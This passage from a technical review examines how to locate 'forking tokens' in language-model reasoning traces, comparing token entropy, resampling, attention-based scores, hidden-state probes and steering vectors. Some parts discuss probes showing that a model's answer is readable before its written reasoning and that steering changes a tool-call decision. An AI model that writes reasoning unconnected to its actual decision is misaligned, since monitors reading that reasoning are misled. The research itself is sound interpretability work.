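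The figure of 0.3 bits per token is an assumption, but the conclusion hardly depends on it. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* reports average entropies for 1.5-billion-parameter models writing their own solutions. Converted to bits per token, they are 0.65 to 0.81 for a distilled reasoning model, 0.38 for an ordinary chat model, and 0.13 for a base model. Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would give lower values than sampling at 1. Even at 0.13 bits per token, the trace would have about 550 bits of entropy, and the answer would account for less than 0.4% of it.

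The great majority of token entropy must therefore reflect uncertainty about things other than the answer, such as wording, the order of steps, or how often the model checks its work.

The budget also limits how many high-entropy tokens can be forks. Suppose the model chooses between two equally likely tokens, and the total variation distance between the resulting answer distributions is Δ. By Pinsker's inequality, this choice carries at least 0.72 Δ² bits of information about the answer. For a distance of 0.20, that is 0.029 bits, so a budget of 2 bits allows at most 69 such forks per trace on average. The highest-entropy fifth of a 4,208-token trace contains about 842 tokens, so at most 8% of them could be such forks. For a distance of 0.40, the limit is 17 forks, or 2% of those tokens.

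These are upper limits, and the true numbers are probably much lower, since a model usually favours some answers from the start. If one answer is already almost certain, as in most of the CoinFlip texts, there is little uncertainty for forking tokens to resolve.

### Where the budget is spent

High-entropy tokens have the highest ceilings on information, but this doesn't imply that the little information there is must be concentrated at them. It may be, and *ARES* (2025) predicts that it is, after deriving a similar budget from the information that each step adds about the correct answer.

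This is because the budget is so small that it could fit almost anywhere. Wang and colleagues found that about half of tokens have an entropy below 0.01 nats, or 0.014 bits. A trace of 4,208 tokens would contain about 2,130 of these, which together could carry up to 31 bits, 15 times the whole budget for a four-option question. The real total may be much smaller, because many of these tokens are far below 0.01 nats. The tokens between that half and the top fifth by entropy, which include "plus" and "times", could carry far more.

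*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* gives a more detailed version of the budget that counts connectives and formatting separately. Uncertainty about which connective to write can add to the variety of answers only if the choice affects the content that follows. The theorem does not determine the size of that effect, which remains an open problem.

Any argument from the ceiling alone has the same limit. It can show that most high-entropy tokens aren't forks for a four-option answer, but not what share of the forks have high entropy. Measuring that share requires comparing entropy with resampling results.

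### How the choice of outcome changes the forks

So far, the outcome has been a final answer with a few possible values. A more detailed outcome has a larger budget, so more of the token entropy can matter. The table shows the largest possible budget for several outcomes, and its share of the 1,260 bits in the example trace:

| Outcome | Largest budget | Share of token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 bit | 0.08% |
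| One of four options | 2 bits | 0.16% |
| A whole number from 0 to 999, as in AIME | 10 bits | 0.8% |
| A solution method described by 20 four-way choices | 40 bits | 3.2% |
| The exact text | 1,260 bits | 100% |

If the outcome is the exact text, each token's information about the outcome equals its entropy, so ranking positions by entropy is correct. A choice between "Thus" and "So" then counts as a 1-bit fork. The two usages of "forking token" therefore differ in the outcome they assume. But Wang and colleagues are interested in the direction of the reasoning, which is much closer to the fourth row than to the fifth. Even a fairly detailed description of the method leaves about 97% of the entropy unexplained. This fits the finding in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan the solution.

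A connective can also strongly affect the next few words without affecting the answer. With R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* finds that the choice of connective carries about 1.16 bits of information about the first content token after it. This is good evidence that connectives influence the text that follows. But different next words can still lead to the same answer, and a right-or-wrong outcome carries at most 1 bit, so the 1.16 bits can't all be about whether the answer is right.

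High-entropy tokens may also be forks that affect the length of the reasoning. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, examined traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on problems from MATH. Words such as "wait", "check" and "maybe" were common in the high-entropy stretches, and often introduced another round of checking. The team divided each trace at several high-entropy tokens, discarded everything after the last of them, and had the model answer from what was left. This removed 26.8% of the reasoning tokens but lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Discarding the last four segments removed 67.4% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points.

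A late "wait" may therefore determine whether the model writes another quarter of the trace, while hardly changing its answer. Jiang and colleagues cut the traces instead of trying other tokens in place of "wait", so they didn't measure how much a different token would have shortened the trace. Their result also mostly concerns late checks on problems the model usually solves. In other cases, such words can begin a real correction, as "But wait" does in the AIME example from *Cliff Tokens*.

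A shortcut for measuring the outcome can obscure which outcome was chosen. *IAPO* estimates how much information each token gives about the answer by making the model answer immediately before and after the token and comparing the entropies of the two answer distributions. This takes far less compute than finishing the reasoning each time, but it measures the answer the model would give at that point instead of the one it will eventually give. The shortcut is therefore likely to undervalue plans, as forced-answer importance does.

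Differences of this kind may be one reason researchers disagree about what entropy measures. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in earlier work, where some methods shorten traces by removing low-entropy text and others by removing high-entropy text. In its own tests, choosing sentences by entropy in either direction worked no better than choosing them at random. These tests measured whether a model could still answer from the sentences that remained. A sentence where the reasoning changed direction can be unnecessary for that purpose, because later sentences already contain its results.

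## Entropy tested against resampled outcomes, 2025 to 2026

A proper test of entropy would compare the entropy at each position in a text with a map of the text's forks made by resampling. It could report a rank correlation or, more simply, precision (the share of high-entropy positions that are forks) and recall (the share of forks that have high entropy). No published study appears to report any of these for a full map. The few direct comparisons measure something related. Most other claims about entropy and forks rely on labels such as "planning" or "formatting", which researchers assign without looking at the outcome.

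### How much influence lies at high-entropy tokens

Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, came closest to a full test. They define the forking value of a position as the variance of the success probability over the tokens the model might choose there:

ν = Σ_w p(w) (s_w − s)²

Here s_w is the success probability after token *w*, and *s* is its average before the choice. With two candidates, the forking value is the product of their probabilities times the squared difference between their success probabilities. In the worked example, the choice between "plus" and "times" has a forking value of 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.60² = 0.017, while the choice between "Thus" and "So" has a value of zero. As with the information budget, the total is fixed. For a prompt with success probability V, the forking values in a response add up on average to V(1 − V), or 0.21 in the example.

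The forking value is also the product of the fork probability and the fork consequence. The fork probability, C = 1 − Σ p(w)², is the chance that two independent draws give different tokens. The fork consequence, κ, is half the average squared difference in success between two draws that differ. For "plus" and "times", C is 0.095 and κ is 0.18. For "Thus" and "So", C is 0.5 and κ is zero. C can be calculated from the next-token distribution without further sampling, but estimating κ requires continuations.

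The team took 400 correct and 400 wrong solutions by Qwen3-8B-Base to mathematics problems and ranked the tokens of each solution from highest to lowest entropy. They then drew random positions from 16 bands of this ranking. At each position they tried the two to six most probable tokens plus two random draws from the rest, and generated 48 continuations for each token. The experiment used 3.58 million continuations and about 3 billion tokens.

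Even with 48 continuations, an estimate of a success rate near 50% has a sampling variance of 0.005, about five times the average forking value in the top fifth of correct solutions. The team therefore used a formula in which sampling noise cancels out on average.

The table shows how the forking value divides among the ranks. We calculated these shares from the published averages for each band. The last two columns show how the value would divide if swapping one token for another had the same average effect everywhere.

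| Entropy rank | Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | Correct, if effects were equal | Wrong, if effects were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2.5% | 25% | 29% | 15% | 10% |
| 2.5–10% | 21% | 31% | 34% | 24% |
| 10–20% | 16% | 21% | 26% | 25% |
| 20–40% | 33% | 18% | 20% | 29% |
| 40–100% | 4% | 0% | 5% | 12% |

The top fifth of tokens by entropy holds 62% of the forking value in correct solutions and 82% in wrong ones. A random fifth would hold 20%, but much of the difference follows from the definition. The forking value can't exceed half of C, and C is close to zero wherever the model is nearly certain. If effects were equal everywhere, the top fifth would hold 75% in correct solutions and 59% in wrong ones. High entropy therefore goes with larger effects in wrong solutions, but not clearly in correct ones.

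The figure for correct solutions is also uncertain. The 30% to 40% band alone accounts for a fifth of the total, and the upper end of its 95% interval is 16 times the lower end. The share of the top fifth is 75% or 47%, depending on which end is used.

For forking tokens as we define them, κ is the more relevant factor because it describes what happens once the token has changed. In correct solutions, the typical difference in success between two different draws (the root mean square, which gives large differences extra weight) was 14 percentage points in the top 0.25% of the entropy ranking, or about two tokens per solution. It was about 6 points between ranks 2.5% and 20%, and about 9 points at lower entropies, with a wide margin of error. So apart from a few tokens at the very top, changing a high-entropy token mattered no more than changing a low-entropy one, although many of the low-entropy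 changes involve tokens too improbable to count as forks. In wrong solutions, the difference fell from 6 points at the top of the ranking to about 2 at the bottom.

The data also put an upper limit on entropy's precision in finding forking tokens. An even choice between two tokens whose success rates differ by 20 points has a forking value of 0.01. The average forking value in the top fifth of tokens by entropy is about 0.001 in correct solutions and 0.0003 in wrong ones. Since forking values can't be negative, at most about 10% of those positions in correct solutions, and 3% in wrong ones, can reach 0.01. High-entropy tokens account for most of the influence on success, but the great majority of them have very little individually.

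Recall is harder to judge, because the forking value gives little weight to forks the model rarely takes. If "plus" and "times" were equally likely, their forking value would be 0.09, five times as high, although swapping one for the other would change the outcome just as much. Entropy therefore probably misses a larger share of forks than of forking value. The experiment also counts only success, so a fork between two wrong answers has no forking value.

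### Change points and the probability of the chosen token

Bigelow and colleagues had earlier tested whether forking tokens are simply improbable tokens that send the model off course, in the paper that introduced Forking Paths Analysis. They compared the log probability of a change point at each position with the log probability of the greedy token there. The correlation was slightly positive but close to zero, and many of the clearest change points were at tokens to which GPT-3.5 had assigned a very high probability.

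This is close to a test of entropy, because entropy is low when the greedy token has a high probability, but the two aren't equivalent. Suppose the greedy token has a probability of 50%. The entropy is 1 bit if one other token has the remaining 50%, but 3.5 bits if 32 tokens share it equally. None of those 32 tokens would reach the 5% limit, so Forking Paths Analysis would test no alternatives at the position with higher entropy.

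The positive sign is suspicious because large change points should be impossible at near-certain tokens. As we saw with pivotal tokens, a token with a probability of 95% can change any answer's share along the base path by at most five percentage points.

One explanation is noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero. With 30 continuations, an estimated share near 50% has a standard error of 9 points, and the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of about 13. The logarithmic scale makes the effect of noise worse, because it gives the difference between change point probabilities of 0.001 and 0.01 the same weight as the difference between 0.1 and 1.

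Another possible explanation is an offset of one token. Since o_t describes the outcomes just before token *t*, a jump caused by that token first appears at position *t* + 1. Unless the team shifted one of the series, the comparison would match the jump caused by "Mia" with the probability of the token after it. That token often completes a name or a word and is nearly certain, which would produce a positive correlation.

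The result is still evidence against the idea that forks are improbable tokens, since the hand-checked examples, such as "9" at 54%, don't depend on the correlation. But it provides little evidence about how well entropy finds forks.

### Rollout-based Forking Token Detection

In October 2025, Pang and colleagues proposed using entropy to choose candidates and resampling to test them. Their method, Rollout-based Forking Token Detection, works as follows:

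1. Generate a response by greedy decoding and record the entropy at each position.
2. Take the five positions with the highest entropy.
3. At each one, replace the token with each of its three most probable alternatives.
4. Generate ten continuations from each replacement at a temperature of 0.7.
5. Call the position a forking token if, for at least one replacement, more than half of the continuations end in a different answer from the original response.

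The method takes at most 150 continuations per response. The team applied it to models that decide whether two numbers in a company's financial documents refer to the same fact. In one response, the forking tokens were "transferred" (instead of "financial"), "2024" (instead of "2023") and "different" (instead of "consistent"). The first two affect how the model interprets the numbers, and the third states its conclusion. The test is meant to discard false alarms such as "company" versus "company's".

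The team then compared three ways of training Qwen3-8B. The most successful method trained the model to imitate human explanations, then applied reinforcement learning. Its frequent forking tokens included "different", "not", "annual" and "operating_income", which relate to the task. Of the other two methods, one used reinforcement learning alone and the other put human explanations into the training prompts as hints. Their frequent forking tokens were words such as "but", "if", "because" and "possible". Pang and colleagues conclude that the most successful method taught the model the reasoning pattern of the task.

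The connectives passed a resampling test, which suggests that some high-entropy connectives affect the answer and not only its wording.

However, the test doesn't generate continuations from the *original* token as a control, so it can't show whether the replacement caused the different answer. Suppose only 40% of all continuations reach the greedy response's answer. Then replacing "Thus" with "So" will usually produce a different answer, even if the replacement has no effect. With three such replacements, the method would report a fork 95% of the time. If 70% of continuations reach the original answer, the false positive rate is still 13% per position. Generating ten continuations from the original token too, and comparing the two sets, would mostly fix this with a third more compute.

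The choice of candidates also limits the method. In a 200-token response, the five highest-entropy positions are the top 2.5%. Resampling can remove false alarms from that list, but it can't find a fork outside it, such as the one between "plus" and "times". Pang and colleagues don't report what share of the candidates passed, which would have given a rough estimate of precision.

The data for a better test may already exist, because Ko and colleagues resampled after every token. Computing the entropy at each position would take one more pass over each text and no new continuations.

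### Labels instead of outcomes

Indirect studies sort tokens by their apparent function in the text. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* compares the tokens it labels as planning with the 30% of tokens that have the highest entropy. Most planning tokens fell in that group, but they made up less than 10% of it.

These figures are weaker evidence against entropy than they seem. Together they imply that planning tokens are less than 6% of all tokens, so precision would be below 20% even if every planning token were in the top 30% by entropy. More importantly, a planning token needn't be a fork, since a model may choose between two plans that both work.

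*ARES* counts a token as high-entropy only if its entropy is in the top 5% of its training batch and it belongs to a fixed list of reasoning words. A GPT model compiled the list, which includes "but", "however" and "therefore" and excludes digits and letters such as "A" and "B". This probably removes many false alarms, but it also excludes some of the clearest forks that resampling has found, such as the one in the MMLU physics question, where the answer depended on whether GPT-3.5 wrote "9" or "8".

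*TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that branches responses at high-entropy tokens, has a similar problem. It never branches at listed formatting symbols, including white space, brackets and LaTeX commands, because alternatives there rarely differ in meaning. The rule seems sensible on average, but both change points in Bigelow and colleagues' electricity problem were at open parentheses.

Papers also interpret the same kind of word in opposite ways. *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (2025) monitors entropy as a model writes and mostly flags function words and connectives, such as "so", "but", "maybe" and "the", which it treats as the points that most strongly influence what follows. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) finds that many low-probability tokens are words like "Okay", "Alright" and "Just", which it describes as interchangeable. Both interpretations are plausible, but they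 are based on the meaning of the words, and only resampling could show whether "so" changed the answer in a particular text.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* removes 71 connectives, along with formatting tokens, from each next-token distribution and computes the entropy of the remaining candidates. When a distilled reasoning model wrote its own solutions, only 57% to 59% of the positions in the top fifth by ordinary entropy stayed in the top fifth by this measure. This correction would eliminate the false alarm at "Thus" and "So", but it would also lower the rank of a connective that leads the model to a different method.

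*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) and *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) report the same experiment, which measured outcomes, though not for single tokens. Entropy was high near both the beginning and the end of responses. Replacing high-entropy tokens in the first fifth of a response changed accuracy markedly, while replacing those in the last fifth hardly changed it. By then the answer is usually settled, and the remaining uncertainty is mostly about how to express it. Tokens with the same entropy can therefore have very different effects depending on where they occur.

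### Entropy averaged over a window

*ARES* treats the entropy of a single token as too noisy and averages it over a sliding window. This favours stretches where the model is uncertain for several tokens in a row. If "Thus" has an entropy of 1 bit and the four tokens around it have none, the average over the five tokens is 0.2 bits. A stretch of five tokens with 0.5 bits each would rank higher, although each has only half the entropy of "Thus".

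Averaging entropy over a window should filter out many isolated choices of wording, but it blurs the location of a fork and can hide one in an otherwise low-entropy passage. For example, an equation with high entropy at only one digit would have a low average. Window averages are therefore better for finding difficult passages than for finding forking tokens.

*ERR+* (2026) averages entropy over the trace so far. On AIME problems from 2024, this running average fell sharply in traces that reached the right answer and stayed high in those that didn't. It can therefore help indicate whether a trace is going well, but not which token changed the outcome.

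It is also unclear whether uncertain passages help or hurt. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* describes earlier work that treated sustained peaks in averaged entropy as critical points. Reducing the number of peaks improved results on easy problems but substantially worsened them on hard ones.

### The case for entropy as a filter

Entropy can be useful even if it identifies forks inaccurately, because it is available while the model is still writing. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, ran on 16 GPUs for more than six hours. *TreeAdv* can branch at an uncertain token immediately, estimating entropy from only the probabilities of the 20 most likely candidates.

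False alarms also matter less when branching than when mapping forks. A program that branches at "Thus" wastes some compute on a second continuation much like the first, but a researcher who lists "Thus" as a reason for the model's answer has made an error. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) takes advantage of this difference. It repeatedly resamples blocks of text to improve reasoning, using entropy to choose which ones. Each block it skips saves several rounds of resampling.

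Training results also suggest that the entropy ranking is informative. Zhao and colleagues trained a model by giving more weight to tokens with a higher entropy rank. It scored 33.8% on the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 25.5% when they assigned the ranks at random and 17.6% when they reversed them. Each comparison run used a single random ordering of the training problems. Like the earlier training on a fifth of the tokens, this shows that entropy is a good guide to where training helps, which is not quite the same as where the outcome forks.

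### A two-stage search

The obvious way to combine the methods is to compute entropy at every position and resample only at the fifth of positions with the highest entropy. This saves less than 80% of the compute, because high-entropy positions have more candidate tokens to test.

Our earlier estimate for Forking Paths Analysis assumed an average of 1.5 candidates per position. Suppose that, out of every 100 positions, 70 have a single candidate that passes the 5% limit and 10 have two candidates but fall below the entropy cutoff, as "plus" and "times" do. The other 20 are the top fifth and have three candidates on average. Each candidate needs its own set of 30 continuations:

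| Positions resampled | Sets of continuations per 100 positions | Tokens for a 4,208-token trace | Forks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150 | 800 million | None |
| Those with at least two candidates | 80 | 430 million | None |
| Top fifth by entropy | 60 | 320 million | Any at the other 10 positions with two candidates |

Skipping positions with a single candidate saves the most work. The filter takes no extra computation and misses no forks, because under the 5% rule these positions have no other candidate to swap in. The entropy cutoff saves another 13% of the original total but excludes a third of the positions where a fork is possible, so it seems a poor choice for this kind of search.

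Selecting tokens by entropy makes more sense in a search that follows only the base path, with one set of continuations per position, as in *Cliff Tokens*. Measuring the change at a selected token takes one set before it and one after it, so the top fifth needs at most 40 sets per 100 positions instead of 100. However, by the figures for Qwen3-8B-Base, this selection misses about 38% of the forking value in correct solutions and 18% in wrong ones. Selecting the top 40% would reduce the missed share to about 4% in correct solutions and almost nothing in wrong ones, but it would also remove most of the saving.

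Testing a small random sample of the excluded positions would give an estimate of how many forks the filter misses. A trace of 4,208 tokens has about 3,370 positions outside the top fifth. If a researcher resamples 5% of them, or 168, and finds three forks, the best estimate is that the filter excluded about 60. That estimate is imprecise, because three forks in the sample would be compatible with anything from about 12 to 175 among the excluded positions, but it is better than assuming that there are none.

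### After reinforcement learning

Most of the direct evidence comes from a base model, but many models in use have gone through reinforcement learning, which changes entropy. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares a model before and after such training and finds a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and the change in its log-probability. The 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the total change. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also finds that a trained model differs from its base model mainly at high-entropy positions. Neither result shows that these positions determine the answer, since near-certain tokens change little in training whether or not they are forks.

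Reinforcement learning might make entropy a worse sign of forks. Training rewards "plus" over "times" because "plus" succeeds more often, so "times" becomes rarer and the entropy falls. The reward favours neither "Thus" nor "So", because they succeed equally often. If training removes only the uncertainty that affects success, then a growing share of the remaining high-entropy positions will be ones where the choice of word doesn't affect success. Researchers have not yet tested this prediction directly.

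A fixed cutoff, such as the 0.672 nats used by Wang and colleagues, also becomes unreliable when entropy shifts during training. In nine training runs by Zhao and colleagues, average entropy fell to about 0.1 nats within 25 steps, so at most 15% of tokens could be above 0.672. With DAPO, a widely used training method, the average later rose above 3 nats, where far more tokens would probably pass the same cutoff. Ranking tokens within each response avoids this problem, though Zhao and colleagues suspect that at very high entropy, many top-ranked tokens are interchangeable wording.

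Even researchers who rank tokens by entropy need a new cutoff after training. Zhao and colleagues measured how quickly the fork probability, C, falls with entropy rank during training. From their fitted curves, we estimate that the top fifth by entropy held 71% of the total C in correct solutions before training and 92% after 400 steps. In wrong solutions, its share fell from 60% to 38%. If exchanges had equal effects everywhere, searching the top fifth after training would cover nearly all the forking value in correct solutions but miss most of it in wrong ones, which are often the ones researchers want to explain.

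The team didn't measure the fork consequence again at these later steps, but they ran a smaller version of the experiment on the post-trained Qwen3-8B, with 120 responses. The average forking value was 0.00031 in the top tenth by entropy and 0.00034 in the next three tenths, so ranking by entropy made no visible difference. In the base model, the top tenth's average was 3.4 times that of the next three tenths in correct solutions and 1.8 times in wrong ones. The difference between the two models could be due to chance, because 120 responses leave very wide margins of error. When entropy is used to filter a trained model's tokens, resampling some low-entropy positions in that model as well is therefore safer than relying on recall figures from its base version.

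## Predicting forks from attention and hidden states, 2025 to 2026

Token entropy summarizes only the next-token distribution, which is the last thing a network computes at each position. Before that, dozens of layers process a long list of numbers for the position, called its hidden state. In each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. If these internal numbers, or activations, differed at forks, researchers could find forks in a single pass over the text, without generating any continuations.

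### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues supposed that important sentences draw more attention from the sentences that follow. They tested this on the same 20 traces that they had resampled:

1. Run the finished trace through the model and record the attention weights of every head.
2. Average the weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which gives one number per pair of sentences.
3. For each sentence, average the attention it receives from later sentences at least four sentences away.
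4. For each head, compute the kurtosis of these averages, a statistic that is high when a few values stand far above the rest.

The receiver heads are the heads with the highest kurtosis. Their attention is concentrated on a few earlier sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it gets from these heads.

The heads' kurtosis was fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The top 16 heads tended to focus on the same sentences (a correlation of 0.60), though randomly chosen heads did too (0.45). Switching off 512 of the model's 1,920 heads cut accuracy from 64% to 28% when the team chose receiver heads, and to 37% when they chose other heads, mostly from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, the gap was only four points.

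Plans, expressions of doubt and self-checks received the most attention from these heads, and calculations received little. This mostly matches the ranking by counterfactual importance, except that self-checks ranked low on that measure. Later text may refer back to a check even when the answer was never in doubt.

### Suppressing attention to one sentence

For the second measure, the team masked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and used KL divergence to calculate how much the next-token distributions in each later sentence changed. Because the text stays fixed, the result shows how much the later wording depends on the masked sentence, but not whether the model would have reached a different outcome without it.

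In the base-16 problem, suppression showed a strong link between sentences 12 and 66, which are both about leading zeros. Resampling placed the turning point at sentence 13, which proposes converting to decimal. Both results can be right, because sentence 66 may depend on sentence 12 even though the chance of success didn't rise until sentence 13.

Suppression takes one pass per sentence. For a trace of average length, that is about 600,000 tokens, all processed as input rather than generated, compared with about 60 million tokens for resampling every sentence. The receiver-head method takes only one pass over the whole trace.

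### What a correlation of 0.2 allows

The team compared both measures with the effect of each sentence on later sentences, as estimated by resampling:

| Measure | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention suppression, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Attention suppression, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

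The agreement is weak but consistent. The first correlation was positive in 18 of the 20 traces and the second in 19. None of the three correlations involves the final answer, so they don't directly test whether attention finds forks in the answer.

Suppose a researcher uses receiver-head scores to pick the top tenth of 144 sentences, or 14. With a correlation of 0.22 and roughly bell-shaped data, two or three of the 14 would also be in the top tenth by resampling, compared with one or two by chance. A correlation of 0.34 would raise this only to three or four. Such a score can slightly improve the order in which someone tests sentences, but it can't replace resampling.

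The true agreement is probably somewhat better, because resampling scores contain noise. If half of their variation were noise, a measured correlation of 0.22 would be 0.31 without it. Sentence position could also inflate the correlation, since it affects receiver-head scores. A later sentence competes with more earlier ones for the same total attention, but it is also closer to the text that follows. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge the effect of position and found no sign that it undermines their results. Recomputing the correlation with position held constant would show how much of it remains.

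*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) labels sentences as influential using only receiver-head scores. This is a reasonable way to find sentences that later text draws on, but those sentences aren't necessarily forks.

### Predicting the outcome distribution

In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the outcome distribution itself. They applied Forking Paths Analysis to Llama-3.2 3B Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ten algebra questions from AQuA. They then trained a linear probe to predict o_t from the hidden state at token *t*. The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results.

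A probe might succeed just because the text so far reveals where the answer is heading. To check this, the team gave the same text to another model, Google's Gemma-2 2B Instruct, and trained a second probe on its hidden states to predict *Llama's* outcomes. The table shows the average KL divergence between the true and predicted distributions, so lower is better:

| Prediction based on | KL loss |
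|---|---|
| Llama's hidden states (layer 8) | 0.11 |
| Gemma's hidden states (layer 8) | 0.19 |
| Always the majority answer | 0.85 |
| Equal shares for all answers | 1.53 |

Gemma's hidden states give about nine-tenths of the improvement over the majority baseline that Llama's do, so most of what the probe uses is available to any capable reader of the text. Zur and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to information about Llama's decision that can't be read from the text. This is plausible, but Llama's hidden states are also longer than Gemma's (3,072 numbers against 2,304), which gives the probe more inputs. Using Llama's hidden states to predict Gemma's outcomes would help separate the two explanations.

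A more serious problem is that the team tested the probes on held-out token positions rather than held-out questions. The outcome distribution at token 60 is usually close to those at tokens 59 and 61, so a probe trained on those neighbours can do well using only the approximate position in the text. Neither simple baseline tests for this, but averaging the distributions at the nearest training positions would. Until someone tries that, the low loss doesn't show that a probe could find forks in a new text.

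The error is also large compared with the changes of 10 to 20 points that count as forks in *Forking Fast*. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, a loss of 0.11 corresponds to predicting a 28% share for an answer whose true share is 50%.

Even a perfect prediction of o_t would miss forks that the base path avoids, such as the one between "plus" and "times". In principle, a researcher could find such forks with a probe by appending each candidate to the prefix, running the network once on each result, and comparing the predicted outcomes. That would take two short passes instead of 60 continuations, but the probe would have to work on text outside the base path, which is harder than filling in gaps along it.

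### Steering before and after a fork

The same study tested whether a model is easier to redirect while its answer is still uncertain. Steering means adding a fixed vector to the hidden states to push the model towards a chosen outcome. To build the vector for an answer, the team averaged the hidden states of 500 responses that ended in that answer and subtracted the average for 500 that didn't. For each position in the base path, they generated ten continuations with the vector added from that position onwards. Steering success is the share of continuations that reached the chosen answer, minus the share that reached it without steering.

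The test covered four questions from AQuA, GSM8K and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions), chosen because the most common answer came up only 40% to 60% of the time. In one question, selling a book for 27.50 gives a 10% profit, so selling it for 25.75 gives a 3% profit. At token 114, Llama wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution shifted sharply to "3% loss". Steering towards the right answer had worked fairly well before that token, but its success then dropped almost to zero.

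On logarithmic scales, the correlation between steering success and the probability of the right answer without steering was 0.57 in this text and averaged 0.64 over the four texts. Zur and colleagues conclude that steering works best when the model is least certain.

Their correlation supports a narrower claim because it uses the target answer's probability, not a measure of uncertainty. If the target already had a 95% share, the model would be nearly certain, yet steering could add at most five percentage points. The examples show that steering rarely restores an answer's share once it has fallen close to zero. The evidence also amounts to four texts rather than hundreds of separate tokens, because one sharp drop affects every position after it.

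Finding forks by steering doesn't save computation either, because it needs ten continuations at every position, and ten ordinary continuations would estimate the outcome distribution directly. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reduces the computation by using the hidden states of the first few tokens to predict whether steering will succeed. Its classifier reached a macro-F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, but the steering was towards concepts rather than answers.

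### Decisions readable before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found that a probe can sometimes predict a model's decision before the model has written any reasoning. The decision was whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. They trained linear probes on two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, using two benchmarks. Just before the first reasoning token, the probes reached an AUROC above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random case with a tool call higher than a random case without one.

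Steering along the difference between the two groups changed the decision in 11% to 79% of cases at the highest strength, while a vector from an unrelated task changed none. In one case, a user asks for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explains that it can't play music. With steering, it ends its reasoning by setting the volume to 100. This shows that the direction can influence the decision, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began, because the team kept adding the vector while the model wrote.

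Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the predicted answer through the whole trace in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, probes predicted the final answer well from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. On the harder GPQA-Diamond questions, probe accuracy started near chance and rose gradually.

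Their probe pools information from all the tokens so far. It averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU with DeepSeek-R1, while a linear probe on one token's hidden state reached 32%, little better than chance. This adds to doubts about whether the linear probe of Zur and colleagues would work on new questions, though the models and tasks differ.

### An early reading and a late fork

These results are compatible with forks that occur hundreds of tokens into a trace, because the hidden state before the first token depends only on the prompt and is the same in every run. If 70% of runs end in one answer and 30% in another, a probe on that state can at best predict those percentages. It can't predict which answer a particular run will reach, because that depends on the tokens sampled during the run.

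A high AUROC is consistent with this. Suppose a model calls a tool 90% of the time on half of the prompts and 10% of the time on the other half. A probe that predicts these probabilities perfectly has an AUROC of 0.90, yet on every prompt the model makes its less common choice in one run out of ten. With 95% and 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. The choice is probably even more predictable on many tool-calling prompts, because they either include a suitable tool or don't.

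For the two models, the initial prediction matched the one at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. The rest could be late forks or probe errors. Resampling from the prompt would distinguish them, since a split among the continuations would indicate real uncertainty.

The probes also became less accurate about 5% of the way into the trace, then recovered. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty, which can happen in a single trace. But an ideal predictor can't get worse on average as it reads more, because the text so far always includes the prompt. The dip more likely occurs because a single token's hidden state no longer holds the relevant information in a form that a linear probe can use.

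An early reading close to certainty leaves less room for forks. If 95% of runs succeed, the forking values defined earlier add up to 0.0475 on average, compared with 0.25 when half succeed. The 215 confident MMLU traces are therefore poor places to look for forks, provided the probe's confidence is accurate. The probe was well calibrated for DeepSeek-R1, meaning that predictions made with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. For GPT-OSS, it was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond.

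A jump in a probe's prediction also doesn't always mark a fork. In one trace, DeepSeek-R1 starts answering a question about Python 3 as though it were about Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer reaches 90%. At step 38, the model's reasoning switches to Python 3, and the probe's prediction changes too. Because the question names Python 3, perhaps nearly every continuation would eventually have corrected the mistake. In that case, the outcome distribution would have favoured the Python 3 answer all along, and the probe would have been wrong until step 38. Boppana and colleagues didn't resample these traces, noting that doing so can take a prohibitive amount of compute for models of this size.

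*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses forced answers to draw a similar distinction between when an answer is available and when the model settles on it. A model could often give the right answer straight after the prompt, but its answers then got worse as the reasoning went on and settled for good only near the end.

### Finding the exact step

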